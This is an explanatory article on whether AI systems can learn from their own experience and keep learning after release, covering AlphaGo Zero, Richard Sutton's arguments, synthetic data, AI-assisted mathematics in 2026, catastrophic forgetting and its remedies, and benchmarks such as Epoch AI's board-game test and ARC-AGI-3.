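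AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves and learned entirely from playing itself. In each position it searched ahead using its current network, and the search usually found better moves than the network's first guess. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduced

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where v is the network's prediction of the result, z is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p(a) is the probability the network first gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move. Reducing this quantity teaches the network to judge positions and to guess what the search will find. A better network then makes the next search better.

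After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and it overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after about four hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better-designed network, so its 100 wins don't show how much dropping human games helped. The best evidence that imitation can hold a system back comes from a cleaner comparison, in which DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted people's moves more accurately, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

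In *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo because it learned from experience instead of human knowledge, and that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to have trouble moving beyond it. Patel replies in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that AlphaGo started from human games and still surpassed every human player, although those games no longer helped much once the program had practiced enough.

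Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. A computer can simulate the game exactly, and every game has a winner, even when both players move at random, so the program gets useful information from the start.

A pure imitator can exceed the level of its teachers. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games by beginners rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. Suppose 40% of beginners find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among six mistakes. A network that always plays the most common move will get that position right every time. Choosing the most common move removes individual errors, but it cannot produce a good move that hardly any of the teachers would consider.

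### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton has another reason for thinking that learning can't end when a model is released. In 2024 he and his former student Khurram Javed proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can store a complete and correct model of it, so each has to keep revising an approximate one. Sutton gave Patel the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning what particular clients and colleagues are like, which no training could have fully covered beforehand.

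*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically by treating the agent as part of its world. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could be an agent. However large the patch is, the grid outside it is bigger. The paper then defines a goal called interactivity. An agent scores well if its behaviour keeps getting more complex while staying predictable from its past experience. The paper shows that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best possible score, whatever its capacity.

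The result depends on the goal. The score in the experiments is the reduction in prediction error that comes from continuing to learn, so an agent that has stopped learning can hardly score well. A frozen model might still fill in tax returns perfectly until the tax law changed. How much it loses depends on how quickly the relevant part of the world changes and how much of it was in the training data. It would probably lose more when tracking a colleague's priorities, which might change every week, than when working with prime numbers, which never change.

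Sutton and Javed now run Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that never stop learning. On a Sequoia Capital podcast in August 2026, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they called synthetic data (training examples that a model or simulator has produced) "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's article on the podcast, Sutton objects that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds, and that any simulation covers only a microscopic part of the physical world. Someone also has to decide which examples to generate, which brings back the human judgement he wants to do without.

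Developers use synthetic data anyway, because human text is limited. The same article cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will have used all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032. Nvidia has released about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for training.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models get worse when each is trained on the output of the one before. Suppose a rare word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and a model produces 1,000 words to train its successor. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and once it is lost, no later model can recover it. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that developers can prevent this decline by keeping the human data and adding the synthetic data to it. Keeping the human data doesn't show whether a synthetic example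 is true, however.

In some subjects, a program can check what a model produces. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton count the new proofs as experience, even though a machine produced them, because the proof checker responded to what the system tried. Sutton's objection is therefore strongest where nothing outside the model can correct it, as with a made-up conversation with an angry customer, where only a real customer could show what was wrong.

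### The mathematics of 2026

On 17 July 2026 Sutton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that learning from human data had reached its limit and could not produce new knowledge, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (2026). Two days later, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes, Claude Fable 5 was at work on a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which it found with the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. By early December AI had settled several more famous problems:

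- In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from mathematicians' estimates.
- Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It shows that the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.
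- OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. Doubling the width of two very large matrices therefore multiplies the work of multiplying them by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method students learn.
- Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. It constructed an operation on an infinite-dimensional space that maps no closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space.

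These systems grew out of language models, which learn first from human text and then by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek documented an early case in 2025. It trained a base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, a stage called pretraining, then gave it mathematics and coding problems and rewarded it only for correct answers and a readable format. The model's score on a difficult American school contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. The reinforcement learning took only about 4% as much computing time as pretraining. That share has since grown. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

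Computing time is a poor measure of what each stage contributes, though. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a model that has read a lot of mathematics picks an acceptable step 93% of the time. It will complete the proof in about one of every 1,400 attempts (0.93¹⁰⁰), which is enough for a checker to find successes and for training to make them more likely. A model that chose at random among 1,000 possible steps, only one of them acceptable, would succeed once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts and would never receive a reward. AlphaZero could start from random play because every game produced a result it could learn from, but random steps almost never add up to a proof. Patel makes the same point about the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thinks nobody could have trained from scratch.

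Human and machine writing also contributed while the systems were working. The Vietnamese news site CafeF reports in *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) that the invariant subspace proof grew out of an OpenAI draft, posted on 27 September, that solved a weaker problem. Claude read the draft on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November. This looks more like a mathematician working from a colleague's paper than like the lifelong stream of experience that Silver and Sutton describe.

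The results also bear on whether human judges set a limit. Alpöge directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* reports that Claude then advanced in areas where he had less expertise. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Alpöge released it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that it answers the original question. A system rewarded by a proof checker can find an argument that no human judge would yet have recognised as good.

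So Sutton was wrong in July if he meant models that begin with human text. The results also count against his June claim, as summarised in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. A proof checker can evaluate a language model's outputs, and a model paired with one has made discoveries.

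This evidence fits the 2025 essay better. Silver and Sutton wrote that imitation alone would fall short, and named mathematics as a field where a system's own experience would take it further. That is broadly what happened, although the systems were still built on human text. Researchers could test how much the experience mattered by giving the same problems to a copy of a model that had only imitated text, with the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation.

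Human text is also probably more useful to a machine in mathematics than in any other field. Theorems follow from assumptions that people have already written down, so a machine that has read them has the information it needs and only has to find the proof. Whether a new drug damages the liver, by contrast, cannot be deduced from existing text. Sutton made a similar distinction before the results of 2026, when he told Patel that mathematics is mostly computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

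Even in science, it is hard to separate discoveries a model could make from existing text from those that need new observations. Presenting Sutton's side, Patel suggests that a model trained on text from 1900 could not have come up with relativity. But physicists had published an important piece of the evidence, the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light, in 1887. The double helix is a better example, because in 1900 nobody had taken the X-ray images that revealed the shape of DNA.

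People also build on knowledge they inherit. Sutton told Patel that infants learn by trying things, without examples of what to do, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. Finding and baiting the seals and preparing the meat safely involve more steps than one person could work out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called this a small addition to trial and error. The addition doesn't seem small for AGI, though, because humans are the only animals that do science.

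### Tasks that can be checked and tasks that can be repeated

A proof is easy to check, and a failed attempt uses only computation. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* treats these as two separate properties. A task is checkable if someone can tell whether an attempt worked. It is "grindable", in Patel's word, if many copies of a system can easily attempt it from the same starting point.

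Patel uses the distinction to explain why AI improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites and office programs than at coding. Ordering a particular item from an online shop is easy to check, because the order either went through or it didn't. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them. The developer first has to build copies of the shop, Gmail, Slack and everything else an office worker uses, which takes a lot of labour. Patel also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good training data with images, so the slow progress isn't a clean test of his explanation. He expects AI to become good enough at coding to build the copies itself, which would make this kind of work repeatable.

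| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can a system repeat it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Yes, at the end of each game | Yes |
| Proving a theorem formally | Yes, by program | Yes |
| Adding a feature to software | Mostly, with good tests | Yes |
| Ordering from a live website | Yes | Only with a copy of the site |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Building a company | Yes, after years | No |

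Sutton's objection to simulation helps show which rows can change. Software follows exact rules, so a copy of a shop's website can behave almost exactly like the original. A simulated jury would have to reproduce twelve people's minds, and the only way to check that would be to compare it with real juries.

The number of attempts matters because a single result contains so little information. Suppose a system wants to know whether a new approach raises its chance of success from 50% to 55%. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs about

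16 × p(1 − p)/d²

attempts with each approach, where p is the success rate and d the difference it hopes to detect. That comes to 16 × 0.25/0.0025 = 1,600 of each. Agents in a thousand copies of a shop could make all 3,200 attempts in an afternoon. A lawyer who took 20 cases a year to trial would need 160 years, and the law would not stay the same.

Lawyers learn faster than they would from verdicts alone because they also notice which question unsettled a witness and what made the judge impatient. As Sutton told Patel, people learn from all the data, not just from the reward.

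Temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped to develop, partly solves the problem of late rewards in reinforcement learning. Like the method that trained the laundry robots, it gives credit to an action that improves the predicted final result. Transformer says that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same method. Sutton thinks it would also work for someone building a company over ten years. But the prediction has to be good, and a network that learns slowly might need a great many companies as examples before it could tell a promising sign from a misleading one.

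Patel leaves open whether practice on repeatable tasks can prepare a model for unrepeatable ones, but he takes a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a warning. Amodei said that models may get worse on contexts much longer than those they trained on. If skill doesn't fully transfer from short tasks to long ones, it may not transfer from coding exercises to running a business. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and it is weak evidence, since a model can have trouble with long contexts for technical reasons unrelated to business.

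If transfer is weak, the lack of human-like learning should matter most in work where results come late, nobody can start again from the same point, and success depends on particular people or changing conditions. Examples are running a company, negotiating a peace agreement and turning round a failing school. It should also matter more where experienced people have written little down, because a model then lacks both their records and practice of its own. Mathematics and most programming are at the other extreme, so a system could become far better than any person at both and still be mediocre at running a school.

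Such a system might then help close the gap by building more faithful copies of workplaces or designing a better way to learn from a few events. Patel expects that if language models reach AGI first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's plan.

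## 2025 to 2026: learning that continues after release

School principals and trial lawyers learned much of what they know on the job. A released language model serves millions of users, but its weights don't change after release. Developers freeze them partly because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem researchers have known about since the 1980s.

### How a network forgets

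Suppose a tiny network learns a taxi firm's surcharges. It has one weight for night trips and one for airport trips, both starting at 0, and it adds up the ones that apply. It first learns that a night trip to the airport costs an extra £20. Both weights apply, so training raises each by the same amount, to 10. It then learns that a night trip within town costs nothing extra. Only the night weight applies, so training lowers it from 10 to 0. The network now gets the town trip right, but its answer for the night trip to the airport has fallen from the correct £20 to £10.

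The network could have satisfied both lessons with weights of 0 for night and 20 for the airport, but nothing in the second lesson pushed the airport weight up to 20.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. A single round of training on adding 2 spoiled its answers for adding 1, whereas a child who learns 2 + 7 still knows 1 + 7. Making networks larger doesn't solve the problem, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

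The brain seems to avoid such sudden losses with a fast memory and a slow one. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap little, so a new memory seldom disturbs an old one. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes gradually, more like an artificial network. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex many times, interspersed with older ones. This mixed practice would let the neocortex find the equivalent of 0 and 20.

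Henry Molaison's case showed that memory for skills can be separate from memory for events. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Yet over three days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. A language model with a file of notes has almost the reverse condition. It can look up what happened yesterday, but its network has not become more skilled through yesterday's practice.

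### Changing the weights without losing old skills

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. If training alternates between the two taxi trips, the weights settle at 0 and 20. The developer has to keep the old data and train the model again on material it already knows, but the extra computation can be modest. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training language models on new text mixed with some of the old, and matched the performance of models they had retrained from scratch on all the text. When both sets of text were in English, 5% old text was enough. Transformer's claim that developers have to retrain a model on everything it has learned is therefore too strong. Replay still suits a company's occasional updates better than a model that learns from each user, because that model would need old examples to mix with every small lesson.

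In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind tried to manage without old examples by protecting the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains on the new task by reducing

L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the taxi example, F is 1 for both weights. If L_new is the square of the mistake and λ is 2, the night weight stops halfway, at 5. The network then charges £5 too much in town and £5 too little for the airport. It misses the perfect answer because the penalty protects each weight separately, while the old lesson fixed only their sum. After many tasks, most weights matter to something, and the network has little freedom left to learn.

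A network can also lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained one on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a far simpler network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly gives fresh random weights to the few units that contribute least, so that some units are always ready to learn. This could erase a skill the network seldom needs, because the units that hold it may contribute little to other tasks. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. The photograph experiment only weakly supports that claim, because it measured how well the network learned each new pair, not whether it could still recognise the first pair at the end.

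Google Research has tried to build fast and slow memory into the language model itself. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that keeps changing its own weights while people use the model. In simplified form, each new piece of text changes the module by

M ← (1 − α)M − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

where the module M should return the content v when it receives the cue k. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the error grows fastest, θ is the size of the step, and α sets how quickly old content fades. If the module already returns the right content, the last term is zero and the memory only fades a little. If the text is a surprise, the module changes a lot.

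Nested learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this to a hierarchy in which some weights change immediately and others hold steady. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard language models on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu added that when several learning systems run simultaneously, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake. The method also changes the network's design, so a company can't simply add it to a model it has already trained.

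Small added modules are much easier to attach. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes a layer's table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, then W holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Removing B and A restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares such modules to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust a recipe but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues tested LoRA on programming and mathematics, and found that models trained with it forgot less than fully retrained ones but also learned less.

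Some researchers have had models write their own training data, because a document or conversation may state an important fact only once. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model rewrite a passage as a list of its implications and then train on the list. They used reinforcement learning to favour the rewrites that left the model best able to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The model answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after also training on its own rewrites. But judging each rewrite required a small training run, and the model got worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones.

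### Keeping the lessons in text

The other option is to leave the weights unchanged and store lessons as text, either in the context or in notes that the harness keeps for later sessions. When a long session fills the context, many harnesses replace the context with a summary, a step called compaction.

This approach can't damage what the model learned in training, and people can read and delete the notes. It also suits existing safety work, since many evaluation and alignment methods assume a model that doesn't change, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out. This advantage is partial because a model may behave differently with accumulated notes than it did in tests without them. The model also has to reread its notes every time, and it benefits only from what it wrote down.

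Training can make a model better at writing notes. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one copy of a small model to study another copy's attempts at a few tasks and write instructions for the next ones. The second copy had one try at each new task. The trained copy's instructions helped more than an untrained copy's on most kinds of task that were absent from its training. In some cases, the skill carried over from text-based household tasks to a grid-based game, or the reverse.

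### Is this the main thing missing?

In June 2025, Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and the main reason large companies had not used language models to transform their work. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for a podcast. The models were mediocre at these tasks and did not improve, while the human editors improved by noticing what the audience liked.

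Patel's main argument against notes compares them to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. If each child got only one attempt, and the teacher then wrote instructions for the next child, who had never played, nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Patel had seen something similar in programming, where a model would undo a hard-won improvement after compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it.

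The comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words. Much of what a new employee learns is easier to write down, such as which client hates phone calls or how the company names its files. Patel accepted that summaries work better in software, where most of the work is text. For white-collar work in general, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He also thought that if progress stopped in 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar jobs.

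A common reply is that long contexts may be enough. Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the argument: if a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model could keep all six months in its context. Someone who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day would go through 3.75 million tokens in 125 working days, and six months of video would take far more. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* says that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year. At that rate, a model's context would grow from one million tokens to 3.75 million in less than five months. But growth has been slower lately. The settings in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a board-game test, imply that leading models still had contexts of about a million tokens in August 2026, half of what Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold in 2024.

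*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the more modest claim that contexts and stored memories together can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. Patel doubts that such stores can grow forever. People compress their experience as they learn, which helps them see what different cases have in common, whereas a context just gets longer.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* goes further, arguing that a model reading its context can only choose among ideas that training has made available to it, so an idea far outside that range will stay out of reach however long the context is. This limit matters most for founding a new science and less for learning a manager's preferences on the job, since training has already supplied the idea that some managers like short emails.

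Other replies questioned whether a lack of continual learning was what held models back. In a comment on the 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking. Greenblatt also guessed that a little extra training would make models good at the podcast tasks, and that they failed at longer programming jobs for other reasons. Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because AI able to program better than people would speed up the research.

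Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic were more optimistic still. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Douglas, a researcher, then predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found this hard to reconcile with the laboratories paying for environments that trained models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, since a human-like learner would pick up those skills at work. The spending is weak evidence against their optimism, though, because a company can profit from a model that already knows Excel even if it expects a better learner in a year.

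By December 2026, Douglas's forecast had come true only if read loosely. Models had become better at learning through notes, but those in the main new tests of learning from experience still ran with fixed weights. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still counted continual learning among the things AI lacked, along with memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide (*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). The proofs of late 2026 make reasoning look like a smaller gap than it did in April, although a system that proves theorems may still make elementary mistakes. Hassabis later predicted AGI in 2028 or 2029, so he apparently expects researchers to fill the remaining gaps soon.

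### Practising a board game

Earthborne Rangers is a fairly obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness, mostly by playing cards. Epoch AI chose it for a test because models were unlikely to have memorised it and needed little skill with images to play it. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and has 21 objectives to find and complete.

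Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported that AI models learned almost nothing from playing a board game repeatedly. They could take notes and play up to 30 times, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted towards their score. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played about as well at the end as at the start, far below an experienced player who completed 20 objectives.

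Much of the trouble came from a rule about fatigue. Obstacles and hostile animals remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and got about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, while a random player lost 3.5 cards a round. The models also tried few kinds of deck, even though they could use most of their playthroughs to experiment.

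Bad notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models had trouble turning general advice into good play.

Epoch then had 15 people play the game between 15 July and 15 August, through a text interface much like the models'. They were paid $30 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores. Each could play up to ten times, and the better of their last two playthroughs counted. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining 13 completed all 21 objectives. The recruits came from the personal and professional networks of the people who made the test, and some had played the game before, so their results are only a rough guide to how people in general would do.

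GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than earlier models, partly by exploiting one card that let it avoid much of the planning about fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. In September Epoch AI banned it, because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than the discovery of a single trick. Even so, Epoch reports that since Astra's release, frontier models have averaged above the median person and have occasionally matched the best human player. The people had played before the ban, so the comparison, if anything, favours them.

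A model can score high because it started out better, not because it learned from practice, so Epoch measured the effect of practice separately. It compared a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it had only two and had to do its best immediately. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch had clarified its instructions since the audit, which may explain some of the higher scores but is less likely to explain the gap between ten playthroughs and two. Epoch also found that the more capable models wrote better notes.

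Generality Labs, the company Epoch hired for the audit, praised the game but thought the test made learning harder than it needed to be. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and giving them many more playthroughs. Epoch refused the first two changes, arguing that keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. As for the third, it had found that 18 playthroughs helped little more than ten. Epoch accepted that the test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn. That weakens July's result as evidence of what models could not do, but October's gains came without the extra help.

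### Four other tests of learning from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models on series of related problems in six areas, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which has confusing labels and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. A model that works out the labels early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the table names change, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

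To separate learning from existing ability, they ran each system with and without memory of earlier problems and calculated

gain = (r_memory − r_none)/(r_max − r_none)

where r is the average score and r_max the highest possible. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad managed 18.2%. In poker, software and disease studies, even the best system barely learned. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

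*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 20 invented text games whose rules defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Models play each game five or ten times, and the measure of learning is the average score on the last few plays minus the average on the first few. Claude Opus 5 gained 27.1 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 21.3 in a general one. In a simpler setup with no memory between plays, its score fell by 5.1 points, so memory appears to account for the improvement.

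College students played the same games. The best student in each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code and 80.1 for Opus 5.5 in the general harness. This is a hard standard for the models because each game's best student was chosen from between 21 and 30 players. The average of the top three students was 79.1, below both models. The students explored more. After a disappointing play, the top three set a new personal best on their next play 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the AI systems.

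ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives an agent at least 12 hours on a single hard problem, such as improving a large program or reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal. The agent can submit its work again and again for a score. Averaged over 134 problems, the best score so far follows

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max the level at which the curve flattens, t_mid the time it takes to get halfway there, and β the steepness. If S_max were 60, t_mid one hour and β equal to 1, the score would be 30 after one hour, 40 after two and 48 after four. Each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

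A best-so-far score can rise with more attempts through luck alone. To check for this, the researchers compared one 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 problems. The long run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1, so keeping its experience added about seven points. On 18 problems where successive models all started at about the same level, the gain they made in their first two hours doubled roughly every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

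*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to office work. It has 120 series of five linked assignments from 89 jobs, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one series, an engineer's assistant reviews fixes for a computer chip, tests them, and writes to customers about the faults. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments with one chance to revise each failed assignment, and completed 28 of the 120 series.

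That percentage understates the system's performance, because every assignment it never reached counts as failed. It reached 378 and passed 286 of them, or 76%. An agent that retained no lessons but passed each assignment 76% of the time would get almost the same overall score. The researchers say measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a second run in which the agent's memory is reset before each series.

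| Benchmark | What the system does repeatedly | How the benchmark measures learning | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Related problems in six areas | Score with memory against score without | 25.4% of the possible gain |
| Li and colleagues | The same game, 5 or 10 times | Last plays minus first plays | 27.1 points |
| *EdgeBench* | Attempts at one problem over 12 hours | One long run against six short ones | 6.9 points |
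| *Continual Learning Exam* | Five linked assignments | No separate measure | 47.7% of assignments passed |

The tests disagree partly because they let systems keep different things. On 1 July 2026, Epoch published its finding that practice did not help. Six days later, ByteDance published its finding of rapid improvement. Both had tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. An agent that improves a program for 12 hours keeps the improved program, which contains much of its progress. A board-game player starts each new game with only the lessons from earlier ones. A new employee needs both to build on existing work and to apply past lessons to new work, but Patel's complaint was mainly about the second.

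The best way to store those lessons also varies. Asawa and colleagues usually got better results from complete histories than from systems that condensed them. In the invented games, Kimi K3 scored higher with complete histories than with any method of summarising, but Opus 5 scored higher with two of the summarising methods. Li and colleagues show how a summary can do harm. In a game about making gems, an agent tried one combination that failed, then wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With the complete history, it could have seen how little evidence the rule had.

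A longer context can raise or lower scores, depending on the model and the task. After 12 hours on ByteDance's problems, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000. In the board game, the same model scored 3.4 percentage points lower when it could fill most of its million-token context than when compaction began at 250,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower with the longer context, a loss of nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points higher. So a context long enough for six months of work would help only a model that can find the relevant parts.

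Nobody has yet run a six-month test. ByteDance's longest runs, on 18 problems, lasted 72 hours, and the agents were still improving slowly at the end. A model that learns for three days might keep learning for six months, or its notes might fill up with the kinds of contradictions and anecdotes that the auditors found in the notes from the board game.

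## March to November 2026: machines learn unfamiliar games in as few moves as people

Tests of repeated play measure how much a system improves with practice. But a person who sits down to a new game learns a lot during the first play, and François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, is mainly about learning of that kind. For tasks that a system has learned to a fixed standard, the definition comes down to an average over tasks of

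GD/(P + E)

where E is the experience the system needed, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and GD, for generalisation difficulty, is how far the task departs from both. Suppose two players each start a game with 2 units of useful knowledge (the units are invented) and reach the same skill, one after 2 units of experience and the other after 8. If GD is 1 for both, the first scores 1/4 and the second 1/10.

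Nobody can measure P for a language model that has read trillions of words. Chollet designed his tests to avoid this problem by requiring only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block one another. In each puzzle of the first test, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

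By 2026 the puzzles were becoming less useful as a test. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says it suspects that AI models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the test's colour numbering (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although its instructions had not mentioned it. The puzzles also give the solver all the evidence it needs, whereas a player in a game without instructions has to find the evidence by trying things.

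### 135 games and 458 people

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern.

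Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes win it, and later levels add new rules and combine them with old ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys and flowers. The games change only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each came for 90 minutes, had one attempt at each game, and received about $130 plus $5 for every game they finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten to fourteen people usually tried each public game.

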